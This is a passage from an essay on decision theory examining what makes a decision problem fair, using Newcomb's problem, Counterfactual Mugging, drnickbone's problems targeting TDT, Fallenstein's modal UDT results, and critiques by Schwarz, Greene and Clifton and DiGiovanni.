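The proof is easy if the problem refers only to what the agent does. Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, for example, uses only the number the agent returns. But a problem can also refer to what someone can *prove* about the agent, and then the condition may fail. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box only if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the agent will take one box. One agent always takes one box. Another takes one box unless the axioms lead to a contradiction. Assuming they don't, both agents take one box. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms can't prove their own consistency if they are consistent, so the predictor can't prove that the second agent will take one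 box and leaves that agent's box empty.

The predictor with limited computing power had the same effect when it paid one student and not another for identical scripts. So a prize that depends on a prediction is extensional only if the predictor can predict all kinds of reasoners equally well. Yudkowsky explicitly assumes this for Newcomb's problem.

Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the student loses the million by knowing the forecast, is therefore hard to classify. *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* contains the opinion that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit and fits none of the fair classes discussed there, but also the opinion that some formal notions of fairness include it. If the problem comes up many times and both parties know the earlier results, a predictor that learns from experience can infer the agent's policy, and the prize then looks much more like a response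 to what the agent does. Other decision theorists don't see why anyone should want a definition of fairness that excludes this problem, since some decision theory might handle it well without doing worse elsewhere.

### Problems that can call the procedure but not read it

Another definition treats a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a payoff and a record of what happened. The function may include chance events. It can call the procedure any number of times, giving it a different situation each time and using the choices it returns, but it can't read the procedure's source code. So if two procedures would make the same choice in every situation, no problem of this kind can treat them differently.

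In these problems, a payoff may depend on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. In Counterfactual Mugging, two agents can behave identically after the coin lands tails, yet one leaves with $10,100 and the other with $100, because only the first would have paid on heads. The problem is fair if we compare the agents' policies, which differ, but unfair if we compare only what they actually did.

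*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) similarly distinguishes a decision from a decision rule, which governs what the agent decides given what she observes. It has one diagram for a predictor who forecasts the rule and another for a predictor who forecasts only the decision. *Fair problem class* allows payoffs to depend on policies as well as choices, so Counterfactual Mugging qualifies as fair. It is less clear whether what an agent would have done if the coin had landed heads counts as her "behaviour in the dilemma at hand".

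### Calibration

If a problem is a function, we can put a procedure into it and check whether the probabilities we gave the procedure match what happens. If they do, the problem is *calibrated* for that procedure.

The smoking lesion problem shows how calibration can fail. Suppose half the population has the lesion, everyone with the lesion smokes, and nobody else does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, 99% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get cancer. If CDT agents face this problem and are told these statistics, they all smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, so 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 1% = 50% of them get cancer. The 99% rate for smokers therefore doesn't apply to CDT agents.

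The statistics also don't apply to agents who follow the simple form of EDT. These agents all refrain from smoking because they expect a 1% chance of cancer if they do. Half of them have the lesion, so 50% of them get cancer too. They give up a harmless pleasure because of a figure that is false for people who decide as they do. If a fair test requires accurate beliefs, this case isn't a fair test of the simple form of EDT, though critics often cite it as evidence against EDT.

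The exam with the predictor doesn't have this defect. The predictor models whichever procedure we test and is right 99% of the time. Whatever decision theory a student follows, she is correct to believe that her account is 99% likely to be full if she writes the proof.

What calibration requires is less clear when a predictor asks about situations that don't arise. On tails in Counterfactual Mugging, the predictor has to ask the procedure what it would do after seeing heads. A loose form of the condition permits this. A stricter form requires the procedure to account for the possibility that the question is hypothetical. The loose form favours UDT, whose agent pays the $100 without any doubt about where she is. The stricter form suits theories that rely on the agent's uncertainty about whether she is in a simulation, such as Cooper and colleagues' approach.

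The philosopher David Lewis argued against a requirement like this because he wanted decision theory to be able to advise people who are somewhat wrong about themselves. But we can advise a student well about what to do given her mistaken beliefs without treating her marks as a test of our theory. And to compare two procedures, we need only a problem that is calibrated for both of them, not for every procedure.

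### Seven rules compared

The table shows how these definitions apply to seven rules, assuming that the agents know the rule and that their other beliefs are accurate. The fourth column shows how the extensionality condition applies when the output is only the answer or act, and the fifth shows how it applies when the output is the whole script.

| The payoff depends on | Only choices matter (Yudkowsky) | Only behaviour in the dilemma matters (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Same answer or act, same payoff | Same script, same payoff | The problem can call the procedure without reading it |
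|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The script | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | If the procedure returns a script |
| The script and the scratch paper | Yes, for written work | Yes, for written work | No | No | If the procedure returns both |
| Choosing by alphabetical order | No | No | No | No | No |
| Whether the agent's source code is a prime number | No | No | No | No | No |
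| A demon's brain scan, which punishes rationality | No | No | No | No | No |
| An intention to drink a toxin | If intention and act match | If intention and act match | If intention and act match | If intention and act match | If intention and act match |

The student chooses what to write on her scratch paper, just as she chooses her final answers, so an examiner who marks both is still marking her choices. If the examiner could also mark her unwritten thoughts, the rule would be closer to a prize for choosing by alphabetical order.

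Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the demon ignores what the agent will do. Yudkowsky describes a predictor who hates the followers of some theory Q and leaves their opaque box empty whatever they choose. Nobody gains by leaving the $1,000, so every agent takes both boxes, and Q's followers end up poorer despite making the same choice as everyone else. But in Newcomb's problem, anyone who predictably takes one box can expect the million, whatever their reasons.

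Nozick's original problem mixes the two. In a footnote, he specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if she predicts that the agent will decide by tossing a coin. An agent who takes one box because of a coin toss then does worse than one who reasoned her way to the same choice. Yudkowsky concludes that the original Newcomb's problem isn't decision-determined. It could still be fair if we took the output to be the probabilities with which the agent acts, as Bell and colleagues' predictor does, because every agent who tosses a coin would be treated the same.

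In the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her in the morning, and she can keep the money whether or not she drinks. When the afternoon comes, she has nothing to gain by drinking. If she foresees this, it is hard to see how she could form the intention at midnight.

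If her intention at midnight always matches what she does in the afternoon, the billionaire is in effect predicting her act. If we value a day's illness at $1,000, the payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem. But suppose one person sincerely intends to drink and changes her mind at noon, while another never intends to drink. Neither drinks, but only the first gets the million. Yudkowsky excludes such cases by assuming that the predictor forecasts what the agent will finally do and ignores any resolutions she makes along the way.

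We could instead count the intention as part of the output. On Hedden's view, an agent's options are her possible decisions, so deciding at midnight to drink the toxin might be one of them. But she can't bring about that decision just by seeing that it would pay well. If she can't bring it about, it isn't an option for her, and failing to win the prize doesn't show that she chose badly.

### Is the prime-number case a decision problem at all?

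The prime-number rule comes from an online discussion of updateless decision theory. The agent's program is a string of symbols that can be read as one large number, and the rule pays the agent a dollar if that number is prime. One participant called this a stupid problem and denied that it was a decision problem. He wanted to give the agent a description of the world, get a strategy back, and feed only the strategy into the world, so that the payoff couldn't depend on the agent's source code. He argued that if it does, we lose the distinction between a question and its answer, and between an answer and the method that produced it.

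Other participants preferred to describe the world as a program that takes no input and contains the agent. They pointed out that people are part of the world they are trying to affect. On their view, an agent can consider the prime-number problem like any other and correctly conclude that its action makes no difference. They were willing to pick out a class of fair worlds and try to do well only in those. They also asked who would separate the question from the answer, because an agent in the real world doesn't receive its problem with the two already separated.

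The two sides disagreed about whether a theory of decision has to cover such a world, but neither thought the dollar showed anything about how well an agent decides. Their disagreement matters for designing a theory, since an agent may have to work out how the outcome depends on its choice. It makes little difference to a comparison of two procedures whether we call the prime-number case an unfair problem or not a decision problem at all.

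Even if an agent could edit its own code, its payoff would still depend partly on the code it started with. That code would play the same role as the gene in the story about chewing gum. The agent could choose to earn the dollar by adding a meaningless comment and varying the wording until the whole program, read as a number, was prime. A program of 1,000 characters corresponds to a number with about 8,000 binary digits, and roughly one in 5,500 numbers of that size is prime, so this would take a few thousand attempts. But an agent whose code happened to be prime already would get the dollar for doing nothing, while another agent that did nothing would usually get nothing.

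One participant in another online discussion took "unfair" to mean, roughly, that the environment requires the agent's internals to be a particular way, but thought that some such requirements could be fair. A time limit may be an example. If two students would eventually write the same script but one needs two hours, a one-hour exam favours the faster thinker. The exam still satisfies the definitions above, because the slower student's unfinished script gets the same marks as it would if anyone else handed it in. An examiner who timed the students' thinking and deducted marks for slowness would violate those definitions by giving identical scripts different marks, unless the time of handing in also counted as output.

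### Fairness depends on what counts as output

The same rule can therefore pass or fail depending on what we count as output. Nozick's problem was unfair when we counted acts as the output and fair when we counted probabilities, and Counterfactual Mugging was unfair for acts and fair for policies. Similarly, the two students who answered 408 got different marks for their working, which is unfair if the output is the answer but fair if it is the whole script, because their scripts differed.

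We can make this explicit by writing O(*A*) for the output of procedure *A*. A rule *P* is extensional relative to O if

O(*A*) = O(*B*) implies *P*(*A*) = *P*(*B*)

Adding detail to the output makes the condition easier to satisfy, because fewer pairs of procedures then have the same output. If a rule passes when the output is the answer, it also passes when the output is the script, since two students with the same script have the same answer. But a rule can pass when the output is the script and fail when it is only the answer.

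The earlier example with three lines of working had 2 possible answers and 128 possible scripts. Suppose an examiner awards only a pass or a fail. If she must give the same mark to students with the same answer, she has 2 × 2 = 4 possible marking rules. If she only has to give the same mark to students with identical scripts, she has 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. One of these rules passes exactly the scripts whose second line begins with a 7.

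We could go further and count every step of the agent's thought as output. The prize for choosing by alphabetical order would then be extensional, because two agents with the same thoughts would either both win it or both lose it. The demon's punishment would also be extensional if it depended only on the agent's thoughts. The prime-number rule might still not be, because two programs can carry out the same steps and differ in a comment. We could fix that by counting the source code as output too, but then no rule would be unfair.

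Extensionality alone therefore can't show that an examiner who grades a way of thinking is fair, because we can make almost any reward for a way of thinking satisfy extensionality by including enough in the output.

### Every script must be available to every procedure

To rule out these cases, we must also require that every procedure we compare can produce every script the rule might reward. If the script includes all of an agent's thoughts, the prize for choosing alphabetically fails this condition, because a procedure that always begins by comparing expected values can't produce a script without that comparison. Even if the agent wants the prize, working out that she should think alphabetically puts other thoughts in her script.

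Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a similar idea when they defend Newcomb's problem. They say that arguing that agents have no say in which decision procedure they implement is quite different from arguing that they have no say in which action they output. A CDT agent can take one box, and only its own view of which choice is better stops it from doing so. The problem is meant to test that view.

"Able to produce" has to mean that the script is one of the agent's options, which she would hand in if she decided to. Suppose a student's procedure is to write "7" as the answer to every question. She could write 408, but she never does because her procedure never selects it, so her poor marks on an exam that rewards 408 count against the procedure. The agent who compares expected values is in a different position, because deciding not to have such thoughts wouldn't remove them from her script.

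The condition also determines how much to include in the output. If every procedure can choose its working as well as its answer, we can treat the script as the output. If some procedures can choose only their answers, a test that marks the working is unfair to them, even though it is extensional relative to scripts. So the examiner can't make a rule fair just by announcing that everything counts as output.

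### The effect of scratch paper

Private scratch paper makes it easier to meet this condition. Suppose one student can carry out the approved method 60% of the time, and another knows what approved working looks like but can use only the shortcut. Without scratch paper, the second student can't reliably write approved working above a right answer. If the working earns 6 marks, her best plan may be to hand in the shortcut and average 3.8, while the first student averages 8.4. Both might compare their options perfectly well, in which case the 4.6-mark gap reflects what they can write rather than how well they choose.

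With scratch paper, the second student can find 408 by the shortcut and work backwards to the lines 340 and 68. Both students can now hand in the script that earns all 10 marks. If one of them writes only "408" because she didn't think about the marking rule, her lower mark is evidence about how she chose her script. But the examiner can no longer tell from the marks how either student multiplied 17 by 24.

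If the students have no scratch paper and can't do the sum in their heads, the working on the page is the working they used, so the marks do test their reasoning. However, a student whose procedure doesn't use the approved steps can no longer produce the script that the examiner rewards, so we can't say that she chose badly by not producing it.

In an extreme version of the exam, the examiner prints all 128 scripts and asks each student to tick one. Every student can pick any script, so a rule that rewards students based on the script they tick is a fair test of how they choose. But nobody would call the working on that script the student's own reasoning.

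The trade-off is weaker for questions such as factoring 8,051, where scratch paper doesn't help the student fake the working. If she didn't copy, her marks are then good evidence that she can factor numbers. But the problem remains for comparing decision procedures, because if one student can factor 8,051 and the other can't, the difference in their marks may be entirely due to their arithmetic.

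It helps to test both procedures in the same student, or in two students with the same abilities. This also controls for scripts that are available to everyone but take some students much more effort. Suppose writing out the proof takes one student effort worth $1,000 and another effort worth $1,200,000. Against the 99% predictor, the first student can expect $990,000 − $1,000 = $989,000 if she writes it. The second can expect to lose $210,000 if she writes it and to gain $10,000 if she leaves it out. Under EDT and FDT, she should leave it out if the predictor models her reasoning. She then ends up much poorer than the first student, even though both may be following the same procedure.

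The two procedures may still need different amounts of time. If one compares whole policies and the other compares single acts, the first may run out of time. Giving both an hour treats them equally, and failing to finish is a real drawback of the slower procedure for anyone who has only an hour. But it doesn't show that the slower procedure would choose worse with more time, so an exam can be a fair test of two procedures under a time limit without being a fair test of the theories behind them.

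### Why anyone should care about fairness

Real examiners, drivers and opponents don't have to be fair. Yudkowsky asks what good it does to object that real life is unfair. An agent stranded in the desert still needs a lift, even if the driver judges her by how readily she blushes.

Agents who reason well can also create unfair problems for each other. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player accepts $1 when the proposer is a rock with "I want $9" written on it, because refusing can't influence a rock. She refuses the same $1 from a player who is trying to exploit her, because a policy of accepting would encourage such proposals. That player gets nothing for the same proposal that gets the rock $9. The payoff depends on why the proposer asked for $9, so the game isn't fair to the proposer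 by the definition in *Fair problem class*. Critics have used this example against the claim that theories such as FDT do best on fair problems. If playing against a follower of such a theory isn't a fair problem, the claim leaves out some of the most interesting opponents.

Some decision theorists therefore prefer to look for a procedure that does well on the problems an agent will actually face. Suppose procedure X earns 10 marks more than procedure Y on each fair exam, but 90 fewer whenever an examiner rewards choosing alphabetically. A programmer who expects more than one exam in ten to be of the second kind should install Y. A combined procedure might do better still by working out which kind of examiner it faces and then using X or Y accordingly. But an examiner who reads thoughts could refuse to reward an alphabetical choice if the agent had first worked out who the examiner was.

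## Fair marking rules that still defeat a given procedure

An examiner can mark students solely on what they hand in and still ensure that everyone who follows a particular decision procedure does worse than the rest. In 2012, an online author called drnickbone published two problems that work this way.

Both target timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky developed before FDT. Like an FDT agent, a TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

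### Two problems aimed at one theory

In the first problem, a truthful predictor shows the agent Newcomb's two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. She explains that she has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. If the simulated agent took one box, she put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and if it took both, she left the opaque box empty.

A TDT agent reasons that the simulated agent will make the same choice it does. Taking one box is therefore worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so it takes one. A CDT agent takes both boxes, as always, but this time the opaque box is full, so it leaves with $1,001,000. An EDT agent can work out that the simulated agent took one box, and its own choice is no evidence about what a TDT agent did, so it takes both boxes too.

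This costs the TDT agent only $1,000, but the predictor can increase the gap by putting more in the transparent box. If that box holds $900,000, the TDT agent still prefers $1,000,000 to $900,000, and everyone else gets $1,900,000.

The second problem has ten numbered boxes, and the agent may take only one. The predictor has run many simulations of a TDT agent on this problem and put $1,000,000 in the box the TDT agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, she chose the lowest-numbered one.

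The TDT agent's chance of winning is the smallest of its ten probabilities. These add up to 100%, so the smallest can't be more than 10%, and the agent does best by choosing each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, so the money goes into box 1, and the agent wins $100,000 on average. Anyone else can work this out and take box 1. The TDT agent can work it out too, but if it chose box 1, the simulated agent would as well, and the money would be in box 2.

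| | First problem, $1,000 in the transparent box | First problem, $900,000 in the transparent box | Ten boxes | A hundred boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 on average | $10,000 on average |
| Rival who reasons as above | $1,001,000 | $1,900,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The rules in both problems are extensional, because the boxes hold the same money whoever the agent is. Anyone who takes box 1 of the ten gets the million, including a TDT agent who happens to pick it.

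The TDT agent can't avoid this problem by turning itself into a CDT agent beforehand. The simulated agent would have done the same and taken both boxes, so the real agent would get only $1,000. Slightly changing its own code doesn't help either if the agent still regards the simulated agent as carrying out the same computation.

A random bit in every TDT agent's code might help with the ten boxes. Suppose agents with a 0 always take box 1 and agents with a 1 always take box 2. The money goes into whichever of those two boxes the simulated agent doesn't take, so the real agent wins when its bit differs from the simulated one, which is half the time. A rival who doesn't know the simulated bit can't do better. But a predictor who copies the real agent's bit, or who simulates both kinds of agent, can leave the TDT agent with nothing.

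It matters that the predictor simulates a TDT agent no matter who is playing. Suppose instead that she simulated the actual player and put $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulation didn't choose. Every player would do best to toss a coin and would win $50 on average, so none would have an advantage over the others.

### A recipe for any procedure

Some readers doubted that drnickbone's problems were well defined, since each refers to how an agent handles that very problem. Benja Fallenstein answered this doubt by constructing such problems in provability logic. The construction works against any decision theory T that the logic can express, as long as there are at least two actions and two outcomes:

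1. Write a rule that compares the agent's action with a second action, which we leave blank for now. If they match, the agent gets the second-best outcome. If they differ, it gets the best.
2. Fill in the blank with the action that T takes in the resulting problem.
3. Give the problem to any agent. One that acts as T does gets the second-best outcome, and one that does anything else gets the best.

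The second step looks circular, because the resulting problem depends on what goes in the blank. Fallenstein requires that T refer to the problem only through what can be proved about it, without running it. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some action fits the blank, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. Once filled in, the blank is the same for every agent, and the rule uses only the agent's action, so the problem is provably extensional.

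This defeats modal UDT, a version of UDT that reasons by proofs. Like the proof-searching agent in Agent Simulates Predictor, it goes through the outcomes from best to worst, trying the actions in order for each one, until it can prove "if I take this action, I get this outcome". It considers proofs of every length from the standard axioms of arithmetic, which no real computer could do.

Suppose there are two actions and modal UDT is the target. It can prove that its action will match the blank, and therefore that it won't get the best outcome. If it found a proof of "if I take action 1, I get the best outcome", it could also prove that it doesn't take action 1. But finding the first proof would make it take action 1, so it would have proved something false from its axioms. The axioms are true, so no such proof exists, and the same goes for action 2. Modal UDT then moves on to the second-best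 outcome, proves that action 1 leads to it, and takes action 1. An agent that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome.

### What a few more axioms can do

Fallenstein also proved that for every provably extensional problem, modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get if we first add a suitable finite set of true axioms.

A provably extensional problem assigns one outcome to each action, and the extra axioms can list these outcomes. In the last example, the axioms would be "anyone who takes action 1 gets the second-best outcome" and "anyone who takes action 2 gets the best outcome". Modal UDT can then prove that taking action 2 leads to the best outcome, so it takes action 2. It also cannot be misled by a proof that some action leads to an outcome better than any agent can get. If it found such a proof, it would take that action and, since its axioms are true, get that outcome, which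 is a contradiction.

For every provably extensional problem, some version of modal UDT does best on it, but no single version does best on all of them. These two results are compatible because adding axioms creates a new procedure. The old problem still gives the second-best outcome for the old procedure's action, but the new procedure doesn't take that action. We can then apply the recipe again to build a problem that defeats the new procedure.

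*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that the axioms don't have to list every outcome. If the axioms let modal UDT prove which action a rival takes and what the rival gets, modal UDT can also prove that it would get the same by taking the same action. It searches from the best outcome downwards, so it does at least as well as the rival. A comment on the result adds that a strong enough axiom about the consistency of arithmetic can replace the special axioms for each problem and rival.

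### Nine marks for one script

The same construction works for exams. Suppose the examiner works out which script a student following procedure T would write under her marking rule. She gives that script 9 marks and any other script 10, so a student who follows T gets 9. Another student who writes the same script but changes "17 × 20 = 340" to "20 × 17 = 340" gets 10.

This rule passes both earlier tests, because two students with the same script get the same marks and every student can write every script. Telling the student about the rule in advance doesn't help her as long as she follows T, since whatever T tells her to write is the script that earns 9. Even if the examiner gave 10 marks only to scripts that deserve full marks by ordinary standards, a student following T would still lose a mark if at least two scripts met those standards.

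If only the answer counted as output, the examiner would have to give 9 marks to everyone who gave the same answer as T. Suppose 128 students each hand in a different one of the 128 scripts from the earlier example. Half of them give T's answer, so under answer-only marking, 64 get 9 marks and the class average is 9.5. When the whole script counts, only the student whose script matches T's gets 9, and the average is about 9.99.

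With a longer script, she needs to know almost nothing else about the student. Few procedures would produce exactly the same 150-word essay, so a rule about that essay affects almost only students who use one of those procedures. If every thought counted as output, penalising T's output would be almost the same as penalising people for following T.

A richer output can either help or hurt T if T can choose at random in a way that the examiner can't foresee. Suppose she gives 9 marks to the script T is most likely to write, breaking ties by some fixed order, and 10 to any other. If T chooses evenly among 128 scripts, it loses a mark only once in 128 exams, whereas with two answers it would lose one half the time. If she instead follows drnickbone's second problem, and gives 10 marks to the script T is least likely to write and nothing to the others, T averages 5 marks with two answers and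 only about 0.08 with 128 scripts. A rival who can work out the winning script gets 10 either way.

### Whether the winner only knows more

One reply is that the rival wins only because it computes more. To find the money in the ten-box problem, it must work out what TDT would do and then reason one step further. It isn't surprising that an agent with a little more time to think does better. If the losing agent were told what the rival does, it could do the same, as the stronger result about modal UDT shows.

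But some winners don't compute anything. An agent that always takes the lowest-numbered box wins the ten-box problem, and one that always takes action 2 beats modal UDT, which can search through proofs of every length. Defenders of the reply can say these agents are just lucky. Their habit would fail if the predictor broke ties in favour of the highest number, and a programmer who gave an agent this habit because of the predictor's rule would have done the calculation herself.

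The CDT agent in drnickbone's first problem wasn't lucky in this way. Taking both boxes gains it $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box, so it doesn't need to know anything about the simulation. Telling the TDT agent about the CDT agent's winnings helps only if the simulated agent isn't told too. If both are told, they still carry out the same computation, so the TDT agent still has reason to take one box.

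### The problems an agent is likely to meet

If every procedure loses on some problem, there is more reason to adopt the earlier proposal and compare procedures on the problems they will probably face. Suppose an agent meets only Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is never wrong, and drnickbone's first problem. TDT earns $999,000 more than CDT in Newcomb's problem and $1,000 less in drnickbone's. TDT therefore does better overall if more than 0.1% of the problems are Newcomb's. If we replace drnickbone's problem with the ten boxes, where TDT loses $900,000 on average, the threshold rises to about 47%.

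The mix may depend on which procedures people use. A thief who wants to open safes will learn how most owners choose their combinations. If most use a birthday, an owner who uses the number of her first house is safer, but only until enough people copy her. Similarly, a predictor who wants to exploit agents has the most to gain by simulating the most common decision theory. A theory's results could then get worse as more agents adopt it, even though its advice stayed the same.

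Some decision theorists conclude that we shouldn't commit ourselves or our machines to one formal theory while we know so little about the problems ahead. They would rather build agents that keep reasoning about decision theory, as people do. Such an agent could drop a theory once predictors began to exploit it, but a predictor who could simulate the agent's continuing reasoning could target that too.

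### Riches for the irrational

Gibbard and Harper conclude that a good predictor can make irrationality pay, which suggests that we shouldn't count winnings at all. Lewis agrees with them in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argues that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million there when they chose. He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the irrational choice doesn't cause the payment.

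Lewis nevertheless concedes that one-boxers can consistently reject this moral. He imagines a predictor who tries to do to EDT what Newcomb's predictor does to CDT, by leaving the million only if she predicts the choice that EDT calls irrational. Let *p* be the probability of the million given one-boxing, and *q* the probability given two-boxing. With the usual prizes, EDT favours one-boxing when *p* is greater than *q* + 0.001. There are three cases:

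- If *p* is less than *q* + 0.001, one-boxing is irrational by EDT's standard. The predictor then pays one-boxers, so *p* is close to 1 and *q* is close to 0, which contradicts the assumption.
- If *p* equals *q* + 0.001, neither choice is irrational. She never pays, so *p* and *q* are both about 0, and again the assumption fails.
- If *p* is greater than *q* + 0.001, two-boxing is irrational. She pays two-boxers, so *q* is close to 1 and *p* is close to 0, another contradiction.

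Nobody can announce a rich reward for the choice that is irrational under EDT, because the announcement would make that choice rational under EDT. Lewis calls this a standoff. *Richness and rationality* likewise defends the view that the argument from riches doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

Lewis's proof is about what an agent can expect from her own choices. It doesn't rule out a predictor who makes EDT agents poorer than others. If the predictor in drnickbone's first problem simulated an EDT agent, real EDT agents who treated the simulation as evidence about themselves would take one box, and CDT agents would again leave with $1,000 more.

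The losers in drnickbone's problems can't use every excuse that two-boxers use. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer Chloe complains that it is unfair to compare her with the one-boxer Erica, who had more money in front of her. That complaint is reasonable in Newcomb's problem, but in drnickbone's first problem the TDT agent and its rival have the same money in front of them, and the TDT agent leaves $1,000 behind. Its best defence is that if its procedure had chosen both boxes, there would have been no million to take, though a causal decision theorist will answer that the million was already there.

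### Schwarz on the measure of success

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents depends on how we measure success, what environment the agents are in and what they care about. His main example is a blackmailer who threatens to reveal a ruinous secret unless the victim pays $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay. FDT can recommend refusing, because the blackmailer rarely threatens people who would refuse. Schwarz finds this advice insane, since the person deciding has already received the threat.

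Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay but only one in a million of those who wouldn't. Across the whole population, refusers lose an average of 10 cents and payers lose $1. Among people who have received the threat, refusers lose $100,000 and payers still lose $1. Both comparisons are correct, but the first favours refusing and the second favours paying.

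A commenter objects that Schwarz overstates how firmly FDT rules out paying, since it recommends paying if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. With these figures, an FDT agent should pay if the blackmailer threatens more than one in 100,000 of the refusers. Schwarz accepts this, but replies that a blackmailer could be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, and that this advice would still be wrong. He would rather test theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. CDT generally does better on that test, but he admits he can't prove it is the right test.

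Schwarz also doubts that the notion of a fair problem can settle the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares require the outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma. If this means evidential dependence, Schwarz says, EDT will often do better. If it means the kind CDT uses, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. He sees a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

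Schwarz adds that we can often get the benefits of FDT by changing what an agent wants. Suppose two clones each get 1 year in prison if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. One who cares equally about her clone's sentence compares their total years in prison. If the clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if the agent does too and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 years whatever the agent does, so she has no reason to confess. Critics answer that this approach blurs the difference between an agent's goals and its way of pursuing them. Changing the agent's goals in this way also doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, where the caring agent still takes both boxes, though Schwarz thinks such cases hardly ever arise.

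### Greene's experiments on theories

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) defends judging decision theories by their results. Greene compares a decision theorist to a researcher testing medicines, who changes one thing, such as the drug, holds the other causes fixed and sees what happens. In Newcomb's problem, we can choose what to change. If we change only the act and keep the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always gets $1,000 more than taking one. If we change the agent's decision theory before the prediction, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get $1,000,000, and the others tend to get $1,000. According to Greene, people who disagree about Newcomb's problem are disagreeing about which of these experiments to run.

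In Greene's trials, the agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, and their rewards must not essentially depend on which theory they use. We learn nothing about CDT from a demon who kills CDT agents, just as we learn nothing about a flu treatment if someone poisons all the patients who receive it. Greene denies that Newcomb's predictor is like this, because the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, not irrationality. Causal decision theorists can still call one-boxing irrational, but Greene thinks they should then accept that rational agents end up poorer.

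The experiment also has to start when the agent could adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, we would be testing whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's own rationality.

Drnickbone's problems are awkward for this approach because they seem to meet its conditions. The predictor refers to TDT, but she doesn't ask whether the real agent follows it. Unlimited time to calculate wouldn't help TDT in the first problem either.

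Greene can reply that a drug may work well with one diet and badly with another. If everyone in a trial eats a food that stops the drug working, the trial is still a fair guide for people who eat that food. Greene suspects that no theory is best in every suitable experiment, and claims only that the rational act is the one recommended by whichever theory does best in the experiment at hand. On this view, losing to drnickbone's predictor counts against TDT where such predictors are common, but doesn't refute it everywhere.

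The choice of experiment still needs a defence, and Greene argues that once we remove differences in ability, belief and luck, it would be odd if rationality made people do worse. A causal decision theorist can answer that the predictor treated the agents differently before they chose, so the comparison has not removed every difference that matters.

### Why winning may not settle the question

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that "winning" gives us little guidance until we decide what counts as winning. They consider four meanings of the word.

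The first is avoiding strategies that are certain to do worse than some alternative. This rules out very little, since agents with very different beliefs can all avoid such strategies. It doesn't even rule out T in the exam with the 9-mark script, because T calculates that every script it could choose would earn 9 marks.

The second is doing well in the long run. Methods with good long-run guarantees usually need many chances to try different options and learn from the results. Clifton and DiGiovanni are concerned with decisions that may not offer those chances, because they may be irreversible and we may never observe their results. A student who has only one exam faces a milder version of this problem.

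The third is past success, which is useful only if we have reason to think that its causes will continue. T's excellent marks under ordinary examiners are weak evidence of how it will do under an examiner who has started to simulate it. And if we believe the causes will continue because that belief has been right before, we need a further reason to rely on its record.

The last meaning is giving the advice that already seemed right, such as taking one box or refusing to pay a blackmailer. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that if we care about consequences, our feeling about an act is not the standard for judging it.

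They conclude that we also need principles we accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor, which gives less weight to more complicated hypotheses. One reader objected that these principles are pragmatic too, since we would drop any that kept leading us to false conclusions. That is probably true of how people come to hold them. But to infer from Occam's past success that it will work tomorrow, we have to prefer "it always works" to "it works until today", and the evidence so far fits both. Performance can help us choose between principles only if we already accept some way of generalising from it.

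DiGiovanni goes further in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, arguing that it is backwards to define winning so that a good theory must cooperate with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma. Saying that we should cooperate means that we have good reasons to, so the verdict can't be one of those reasons. A strong intuition about a case can help us find reasons, which we should then judge on their own merits. The intuition might also reflect a reason that nobody has yet put into words, but DiGiovanni considers it weak evidence of one where we get little feedback on whether such intuitions are reliable.

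One candidate reason for FDT's advice is that an agent *is* its decision algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs. DiGiovanni is sceptical, since he seems to himself to be just a human, but he allows that there may be good independent arguments for it. On this view, the simulated TDT agent and the real one in drnickbone's first problem are the same decision-maker, who gives up $1,000 to secure $1,000,000. If the real agent is only the one in the room, it gives up the $1,000 for nothing. It walks out with $1,000,000 on either view, so we can't use its winnings to decide which view is right.
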